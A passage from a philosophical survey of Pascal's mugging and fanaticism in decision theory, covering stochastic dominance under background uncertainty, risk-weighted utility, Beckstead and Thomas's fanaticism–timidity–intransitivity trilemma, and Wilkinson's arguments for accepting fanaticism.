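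In a second version of the case, after Methuselah chooses, a box draws a random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000. He receives that many additional years, happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative. The first option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, because the box might offset them with unhappy ones. The gamble now gives him a better chance than the first option of reaching at least 100 happy years, or any other total. Tarsney concludes that Methuselah should gamble, and that an agent who adds up everyone's welfare is in the same position because the welfare of distant lives is similarly uncertain.

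The example is persuasive while the box is closed. But suppose Methuselah could open it before choosing. Whatever number he found, he would know his background exactly, neither option would dominate, and he could again take the 100 years. The rule therefore requires him to gamble only because he has not looked, even though no number he could find would require it. *Tiny probabilities of great value* raises this difficulty with the inhabitants of Kepler-186f, a planet some 500 light-years away. It argues that if we cannot affect their lives, learning how those lives turn out should not change what we ought to do here. Tarsney can reply that the closed box matters because Methuselah will experience the total himself. That reply is weaker when the total is summed across strangers on different planets, since none of them experiences it.

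The independence assumption is also open to doubt. Much of our uncertainty about the world's value comes from questions such as which creatures are conscious, and the same questions often determine how much good our options do. If the mugger really has power over 3↑↑↑↑3 people, the universe probably contains far more value or suffering than it otherwise would. The background value is therefore not independent of whether he is honest, and Tarsney's theorems do not cover that case.

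### Permission to pay

Even when stochastic dominance permits the agent to refuse the mugger, it also permits paying him. Refusing cannot dominate paying if both have finite expected values and paying has the higher one. An agent could therefore give one mugger a wallet and the next a house without breaking the rule. Tarsney thinks this is the right result because he considers accepting a long shot optional, not irrational. Anyone who thinks Pascal is mistaken to pay will want a stronger rule.

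This freedom also allows an agent to trade itself into a loss. Suppose Pascal swaps his wallet for the mugger's promise, then swaps the promise for the wallet with one coin missing. If the promise is improbable enough, neither option in either swap dominates the other, so the rule permits both swaps. Making both is certain to leave him one coin poorer than making neither. The rule does not require him to make them. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* treats each choice as a commitment, which would forbid the second swap, but this is an additional requirement that does not follow from dominance.

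In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) objects to replacing expected value entirely with dominance. He finds it absurd to leave the comparison undefined whenever neither option dominates, and would keep dominance as a backup when expected values fail. It works well in such cases. For example, the Altadena game dominates the Pasadena game, although neither has an expected value. Or suppose the world has a 45 per cent chance of being infinitely good, a 45 per cent chance of being infinitely bad, and a 10 per cent chance of being finite. An option that yields 11 units in the finite case dominates one that yields 10, although both expected values are undefined.

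Such failures may be normal. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence supports a distribution over the future's value that, like a Cauchy distribution, has no expected value. If so, an agent that ranks options only by the expected total value of the future can never rank one real option above another. The cosmological prior in *Exceeding Expectations* has a similar effect because it implies an infinite average volume. We can still use stochastic dominance to compare options against such a background, so it is more than a fallback for rare cases.

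Tarsney's later work claims less for the rule. Tarsney's CV lists a paper titled *Expected Value, to a Point* as forthcoming in *Noûs*. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends the broader view that rationality permits a range of attitudes to long shots and excludes only the most extreme. Background uncertainty plays a supporting role in this view by explaining why people with different attitudes to risk will often, though not always, make the choices that maximize expected value.

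### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's risk-weighted theory also makes room for different attitudes to risk. When a gamble has several outcomes, the agent lists them from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement, applying the function r to the probability of getting at least that much:

value = u₁ + r(probability of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(probability of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

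The function r rises from 0 at probability 0 to 1 at probability 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. For the cautious agent with r(p) = p², an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death is worth

−1 + (1/2)² × 3 = −0.25

so, judging the gamble alone, it prefers to do nothing. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers the theory as a possible defence against fanaticism when an agent is uncertain which moral theory is true.

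The defence fails against the mugger if utility is unbounded, because r(p) × u(y) then has no limit unless r(p) is exactly zero, which would be a form of tail discounting. Tarsney's rule avoids this because it never multiplies the prize by a weight. If the probability of the prize is below the threshold set by background uncertainty, no increase in the promised prize can make paying compulsory.

Buchak's agent never prefers a dominated option, so it has to accept any gamble that the background makes dominant. With r(p) = p² and a wide enough Laplace background, it must take the gamble with the two lives that it would have refused in isolation. *Exceeding Expectations* makes the same point about expected-utility maximisers who are cautious about lives. The point also applies to maximisers whose utility has a ceiling, provided that more total value is always at least slightly better. In Beckstead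 and Thomas's coin toss, an agent close to its ceiling turned down 10⁸⁰ years of happy life to avoid one more second of misery. If that agent's utility depends on the total value in the world, and its background is a Laplace distribution with an interquartile range of a billion lives, the longer life dominates and the agent must accept the extra second of misery.

The same effect helps the mugger. A Pascal with r(p) = p² who judged Bostrom's offer in isolation would demand more than 10³² happy days for his wallet. If he cares about the world's total value, and his uncertainty about the background value has an interquartile range of a trillion lives, he must hand it over for 10¹⁸ happy days.

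## Why every fix has a cost: the impossibility results

Each rule that lets Pascal keep his wallet causes another problem. Beckstead and Thomas prove that some failure of this kind is unavoidable, and they introduce the proof with a story. God gives a dying man a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999. The man accepts, and the devil keeps offering new swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the man holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, and he dies that night.

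Each trade seems clearly worth making, but together they swap a year of life for almost certain death. The odds fall below Bostrom's 1 in 10 quadrillion after about 36,800 trades, so anyone who accepts every trade ends up with the kind of gamble the mugger offers.

### The trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas show that every ranking of prospects has at least one of these properties:

- *Fanaticism.* For any sure payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite payoff with that probability is better.
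- *Timidity.* However strictly one defines a slight fall in probability, there is some payoff and some slight fall in its probability that no increase in the payoff can make up for.
- *Non-transitivity.* Some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If a ranking is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability, where "slight" means up to some fixed proportion, say 0.1 per cent. So for any sure payoff x and any probability p above zero, some payoff x₁ with probability 0.999 is better than x for certain, some payoff x₂ with probability 0.999² is better than that, and so on. After enough steps, with a smaller last step if needed, the probability reaches p. If the ranking is also transitive, the final payoff with probability p is better than x for certain. Since this holds for any x and p, the ranking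 is fanatical.

If the permitted falls shrank as the probability approached some value, such as one in a million, the steps might never get past it. Beckstead and Thomas rule this out by requiring that probabilities just above and just below any value count as close to it. One step can then land on one in a million, and the next can go below it.

The proof never multiplies a utility by a probability, so giving up expected utility theory does not avoid it. It also works for harms, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness. The fixes fall under it as follows:

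| Fix | Property | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on utility | Timid | Near the ceiling, a larger payoff adds almost nothing |
| Tail discounting | Timid | At the threshold, no payoff makes up for a slight fall in probability |
| Quantile discounting | Non-transitive | A series of apparent improvements leads to a worse prospect |
| Forbidding only dominated options | Timid | Below some probability, the long shot never counts as better |
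| Risk-weighted utility without a ceiling | Fanatical | A large enough payoff outweighs any weight above zero |
| Lower priors, with expected utility and no ceiling | Fanatical | A large enough payoff outweighs any probability above zero |

The fourth row depends on how timidity is defined. A ranking is timid if the larger, slightly riskier payoff is sometimes *not better*, so an agent that declines to rank the two options counts as timid, as does one that prefers the safer option.

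The last row covers complexity penalties, leverage penalties and distrust of the mugger's word. These change the probabilities an agent assigns to the claims it hears, but not how it values a prospect once its probabilities are fixed. An agent with a leverage penalty might refuse the devil because it doubts that the later tickets are as likely to work as he says. If it accepted his odds, it would make all 50,000 trades.

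Beckstead and Thomas do not favour giving up transitivity, but they think a reader could reasonably become more confident in that option, because their new objections are to the alternatives, fanaticism and timidity.

### A raffle for lives

Timidity looks less strange if the payoff is already enormous, since even a slight extra risk of losing it is then serious. Beckstead and Thomas answer this with a raffle in which there is a 10 per cent chance that someone draws a golden ticket, which starts a machine that saves 1,000 lives. Suppose that, under some timid theory, a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number of lives is no better than this 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000.

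Now suppose someone modifies the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives 99 times in a hundred and only 999 otherwise. This is surely an improvement, because the gain of 9,000 lives is 99 times as likely as the loss of one. After a second modification, the machine saves 100,000 lives if it works and 998 if it fails. After 1,000 modifications, it saves 10^1,003 lives if it works and none if it fails, and its overall chance of working is 9.9 per cent. If every modification is an improvement, transitivity makes the final machine better than the original, contrary to the timid theory.

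A supporter of the theory therefore has to reject at least one of the modifications. Rejecting it means letting a 0.1 per cent chance of saving one person fewer outweigh a 9.9 per cent chance of saving ten times as many. The supporter can no longer defend this as caution about an enormous prize, because the loss is a single life in an unlikely case. The argument applies to every timid theory that ranks all these machines transitively, whether or not it bounds utility.

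### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

Timidity also makes choices depend on lives that the agent cannot affect. In Beckstead and Thomas's argument, three prospects create different numbers of happy lives. The figures here are only illustrative:

| | Probability 10% | Probability 10⁻¹³ | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| C | 1,000 + 10¹⁵ | 0 | 0 |

A timid theory implies that in at least one case, C is not better than B even though C has a far larger payoff and its probability is only one part in a trillion lower.

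Suppose the 1,000 lives in the first column are in a galaxy we can never reach. Nothing we do affects whether they exist, so A is what happens if we do nothing. B gives us a 10⁻¹³ chance of creating 1,000 lives here, and C gives us a 10 per cent chance of creating 10¹⁵. C offers a trillion times as many lives as B, with a trillion times the probability. It is very hard to see how the distant galaxy could stop C from being better.

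Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) develops a similar objection from an old argument in population ethics. If the best reason to have a child were that it would raise the average happiness of everyone who ever lived, the decision could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. That seems absurd, which counts against any theory that makes Egyptology relevant in this way.

Wilkinson assumes that the value of a world is the total value of all the lives in it. If an agent applies a bounded utility function to this total, happier lives in ancient Egypt can bring utility closer to its upper bound and reverse the ranking of two options today. A theory can avoid this by requiring that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome never changes a ranking. But if the theory also rejects fanaticism, its rankings still depend on the agent's *uncertainty* about Egypt, because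 background uncertainty affects which options stochastically dominate others.

Under some theories, saving one life for certain is no worse than a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Suppose an agent who follows such a theory is uncertain about the value of ancient history, and that this uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of a million lives. If the gamble would save enough lives, it stochastically dominates the certain rescue. The agent must then prefer the gamble, although it would not if it knew what had happened in ancient Egypt.

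Wilkinson thinks the next step, which moves the uncertainty to the Indus Valley, is worse. Archaeologists know less about this Bronze Age civilisation. The agent knows that if it spent years studying the site, it would conclude that the long shot was no better than the certain rescue, whatever it learned. Yet until it does the study, it must prefer the long shot. This "Indology objection" has the same structure as Tarsney's case of Methuselah and the closed box. Tarsney accepts the verdict on Methuselah as a consequence of dominance, while Wilkinson would rather accept fanaticism than defend an agent that ignores what it knows it would conclude.

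*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines the argument about distant galaxies and the Indology objection together. The principles behind such arguments lead to fanaticism when prospects have finitely many outcomes, but to contradictions when they have infinitely many.

The Indology objection relies on the principle that if you would prefer one option whatever you learned, you should prefer it now. Suppose a fanatic can have either of two independent St Petersburg tickets. Whatever the first ticket turned out to pay, the fanatic would rather have the second, whose payout is still unknown. The principle therefore requires the fanatic to prefer the second ticket to the first and, by the same reasoning about the second ticket's payout, to prefer the first to the second.

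A similar problem affects the idea that we may judge our effects on each place separately. Let S be the payoff of a St Petersburg gamble, and toss a separate fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1, first planet | 2 | 2S |
| Plan 1, second planet | 2S | 2 |
| Plan 2, each planet | S | S |

Under Plan 1, each planet has a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on, which is the same gamble it faces under Plan 2. Judged one planet at a time, the plans are equally good. But the total is always 2 + 2S under Plan 1 and 2S under Plan 2, so Plan 1 is certain to be better by 2 units.

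Someone who finds Wilkinson's argument convincing can restrict these principles to prospects with finitely many outcomes. The restriction is consistent, but it weakens the argument, because the intuition that Egypt is irrelevant doesn't seem to depend on how many outcomes a prospect has.

In his 2026 book, Tarsney also gives a finite case in which distant lives do seem relevant. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two starships. Under one theory of physics, only the first design works and the universe contains millions of other civilisations. Under an equally likely rival theory, only the second design works and we are alone. Tarsney finds it reasonable to build the second ship, since this makes a universe without any lasting civilisation much less likely. If he is right, some sensitivity to unreachable galaxies is acceptable, but that does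 not justify the ranking of B and C above, where an agent gives up a trillionfold gain in both lives and probability.

### A gamble better than all its prizes

Fanaticism also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas use it to build a general version of the St Petersburg gamble, without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. For any payoff x₀, fanaticism implies that there is a payoff x₁ so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for certain. Likewise, a 1/4 chance of some payoff x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, a 1/8 chance of some payoff x₃ is better than x₂ for certain, and so on. The gamble G pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on.

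In every case, G does at least as well as a ticket that pays x₃ with probability 1/8 and nothing otherwise. That ticket is better than getting x₂ for certain, so G is too. The same reasoning applies to every prize, so G is better than anything it can pay.

This violates a principle that is hard to give up: if one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, it is the better prospect. G is better than each of its own possible outcomes, so the principle implies that G is better than itself, which is impossible. A fanatic could keep the principle by denying that a prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case, but Beckstead and Thomas find this even less attractive than giving up the principle. Bounded utility and tail discounting avoid the problem, because neither allows the series of ever better prizes to continue.

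A fanatic will make choices they could have known would leave them worse off, as Lin did when she made her journey with her St Petersburg ticket.

This doesn't make fanaticism contradictory. As Tarsney reports, Goodsell has shown that a consistent theory can combine unbounded utility with many of the core principles of expected utility theory if it gives up the infinite form of the independence axiom. A fanatic can reply that infinite cases are strange for everyone, and that some rules that hold in finite cases fail in them. This is reasonable, but a fanatic who says it cannot then treat the oddities of timidity as decisive objections to it.

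### From the mugger back to the wager

Infinite rewards make the fanatic's position harder to defend. Suppose an agent would give up any fixed number of happy years for a tiny chance of a long enough finite life. An endless happy life is better than any finite one, so the agent must also give up those years for the same tiny chance of living forever. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. A fanatic offered a finite prize still has to consider whether it is large enough for the odds, but any chance above zero of an infinite prize is good enough, which makes the historical Pascal's wager hard to resist.

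The obsession extends to choices in which every option has some chance of an infinite payoff. Suppose one option gives a two-in-a-billion chance of eternal happiness and otherwise nothing, while another gives a one-in-a-billion chance of eternal happiness and otherwise a magnificent but finite life. We can assume that whenever the second option gives eternal happiness, the first does too, so the two tie in those cases. In all other cases, the first still has a slight chance of eternal happiness and the second gives only a finite life, so the obsessed agent prefers the first. The agent will therefore sacrifice any finite good to raise the chance of an infinite one, however slightly.

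This may change ordinary decisions less than expected. A flourishing civilisation with a long time to search is probably the most likely to find a way to create infinite value, so the agent has reason to protect humanity's future in either case. But its reasons are peculiar. Its main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until someone discovers how to give it infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

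People's choices can also conflict with their reasons. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a utopia or spend their resources looking for a way to get infinite value anyway. Infinity-obsessed descendants would probably choose the research and never stop, even as they grew more and more certain that it was useless.

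### Between fanaticism and its opposite

One can reject fanaticism without accepting the opposite view, that a rational agent *must* turn down sufficiently long shots. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2024) argues against that view. Its central theorem is that if an agent always prefers a large enough sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, whatever the stakes, its preferences will be cyclic. This generalises the cycle that quantile discounting produces.

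Derek Parfit made an older argument of the same form about benefits to different people. Suppose we face 600,000 choices, one for each member of a population. Each time, we can give that person an extra year of life or give everybody an extra minute. Always choosing the year gives everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minute gives everyone 600,000 extra minutes, or about 417 days. Someone who objects to adding up small benefits can sometimes reply that they never amount to a large one; perhaps no number of licks of a lollipop equals a close friendship. That reply doesn't work for probabilities, because enough small shifts always add up to certainty.

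The theorem also shows that a ceiling on utility protects an agent from fewer long shots than it seems to. Suppose utility runs from 0, for a dead world, to a ceiling of 1. Humanity has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of dying out, and if it survives, its future will be within 10⁻²⁰ of the ceiling. The agent can either remove the risk or save a thousand lives. Removing the risk raises expected utility by about 10⁻¹⁵. Saving the lives adds at most 10⁻²⁰ if humanity survives, and even if it adds 10⁻⁸ when humanity dies out, that raises expected utility by only another 10⁻²³. The agent therefore removes the risk and lets the thousand people die, because the future is almost certain to be so close to the ceiling that saving them can add very little.

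One remedy is to cap utility at a level that outcomes can reach. If any world at least as good as a trillion long and happy lives had the maximum utility, the agent would gain nothing by aiming higher. But it would be indifferent between such a world and a better one, even if it could have either for certain. Tarsney finds this implausible.

The theorem can also support a weak form of fanaticism, but only if the agent ranks every pair of prospects and does so transitively. An agent that leaves some long shots unranked does not meet this condition. In the 2026 book, Tarsney defends a middle position he calls permissivism, arguing that an agent can rationally leave such gaps or maximise expected utility with a ceiling on utility. On this view, unlimited fanaticism is irrational because it leads to choices like Lin's, and rejecting all sufficiently small shifts in probability is irrational because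 it leads to cycles. An agent may still set its ceiling so high that it behaves like a fanatic in any case it is likely to meet.

This position is the most careful in the debate but gives the least guidance, since it allows Pascal either to pay or to refuse. It is still timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition, because it permits an agent not to regard some of the devil's trades as improvements.

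### Uncertainty between theories

A person who has read all these arguments is unlikely to be certain of any one theory, and that uncertainty can bring fanaticism back. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that the agent and every theory the agent takes seriously rank prospects by expected utility, each with its own utility function. They also suppose that if all the theories agree that A is at least as good as B, the agent does not prefer B, and that if at least one of them also ranks A strictly higher, the agent prefers A.

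Harsanyi's theorem about combining people's preferences applies equally well to combining theories. The agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of the utility functions of the theories, and every weight must be positive:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

If even one of these functions has no ceiling, the sum has none either, and the agent is fanatical. (Beckstead and Thomas set aside unusual cases in which theories with opposite views of the same payoff cancel out.)

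Suppose Pascal is nearly convinced that his utility has a ceiling of a million happy days, but takes seriously the possibility that every day counts equally. He gives the bounded function a weight of 1 and the unbounded one a weight of a billionth. If he thinks the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of delivering, Bostrom's offer of 10¹⁸ days is worth about a ten-millionth of a day to him, so he refuses. But at the same odds, he pays once the mugger promises more than about 10²⁵ days. Giving the unbounded function a smaller weight would only increase the number of days the mugger has to promise.

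It would be arrogant to give every fanatical theory a probability of zero, since many ordinary moral theories place no limit on the value of saving lives. Rejecting the method for combining theories is more promising. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend acting on whichever single theory one finds most probable. Pascal would then be safe as long as he thought the bounded theory more likely than any other, but he would ignore the rest completely, even when his preferred theory was only slightly more probable and implied little difference in value between his options. Other philosophers deny that there are interesting rules about how to act when one is unsure what is valuable.

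Either view blocks the argument. An agent could also ignore theories with negligible probabilities, as it would ignore such claims from a mugger, but then the problems with probability thresholds would also arise in choosing between theories.

### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks avoiding fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that the research donation, and only that donation, would allow infinitely many happy lives to exist. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research is better, even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the malaria charity could save a billion people.

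Most people recoil from this, and Wilkinson gives reasons to distrust that reaction. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings are good evidence that we handle small probabilities badly, but they don't show that refusing Pascal's bargain is a mistake, because the smallest probability in them is about ten billion times larger than the mugger's.

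Wilkinson also presents a dilemma about scale. Suppose that, under some theory, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives is never better than saving 1,000 for certain. If the same chance of saving some number V is better than saving one person for certain, then multiplying both numbers by 1,000 reverses the verdict, although only the scale has changed. If no number is large enough to make the long shot better, and the same holds for every sure benefit down to a second of happiness, then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where no payoff at the lower one is better than even a second of happiness at the higher one.

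A ceiling on utility leads to the reversal, and tail discounting leads to the jump. Both are unattractive, but an agent that is cautious about large stakes has a reason to treat 1,000 lives differently from one, and the reversal reflects that caution. Wilkinson replies that a thousandth life is worth as much as the first, but an agent can agree with this and still be cautious.

The case for fanaticism is therefore strongest against people who think that value has no limit and that agents should be risk-neutral about it, but these people were already committed to fanaticism. For everyone else, Wilkinson shows that rejecting fanaticism is more awkward than it looks, and the argument from distant lives is the hardest to answer.

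### Doing without a universal formula

One could also reject the demand for a single rule that covers every prospect. Expected utility theory works well for seat belts and insurance, where people can check the probabilities and have some grasp of the stakes. Nobody has tested it, or could test it, on a 1 in 10²¹ chance of 10^50,000 years. A person might use the theory where it works, rely on judgement where it gives absurd answers, and deny that there must be a formula for when to switch between them.

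The trilemma still applies to the judgements such a person makes. If they accept the first of the devil's trades and refuse the last ticket, then either there is at least one trade along the way that they don't consider an improvement, or their preferences are not transitive. In the first case, they may be unable to say which trade it is, just as nobody can say which grain of sand turns a pile into a heap. This vagueness is more believable than a sharp threshold, and they don't have to defend a formula in cases that will never arise.

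Relying on judgement alone gives little guidance when people disagree. Some people would make large sacrifices for small reductions in the risk of human extinction and others would not, and someone who relies only on judgement has little to say to a person whose judgement differs. This approach also doesn't help in programming a machine like the one in Yudkowsky's version of the mugging.

### How much the theorems prove

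The trilemma shows that every theory fails somewhere, but not that the failures are equally bad. The dying man offered the devil's trades does well under two timid theories and badly under a third. On the million-day utility curve used earlier, he makes five trades and stops, with a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 happy years. With a ceiling of 10²⁰ days, he makes nineteen trades and has a 98 per cent chance of 10¹⁹ years. If he has no ceiling and discounts tails with Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, he makes roughly 35,200 trades and is almost as certain to die that night as a fanatic would be.

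The failures may also occur only in choices unlike any a person will face. The proofs assume that payoffs can grow without limit, and they show only that a theory fails at some payoff or probability. They do not show that it fails in everyday decisions, such as whether to wear a seat belt or buy insurance. That has to be judged separately for each theory, and the older thresholds for ignoring small probabilities fail in much more ordinary choices than a high ceiling on utility does.

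Even fanaticism does not settle whether Pascal should hand over his wallet. It implies that some finite reward would be large enough to justify the trade at the odds he assigns, but those odds may fall as the promised reward grows, so it is possible that no promise the mugger makes is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas add that their results concern which prospects are better, and they are not committed to the view that one must always choose the best. If people are free to keep some of their money instead of giving it to the most effective charity, they may be equally free to keep it from a mugger.
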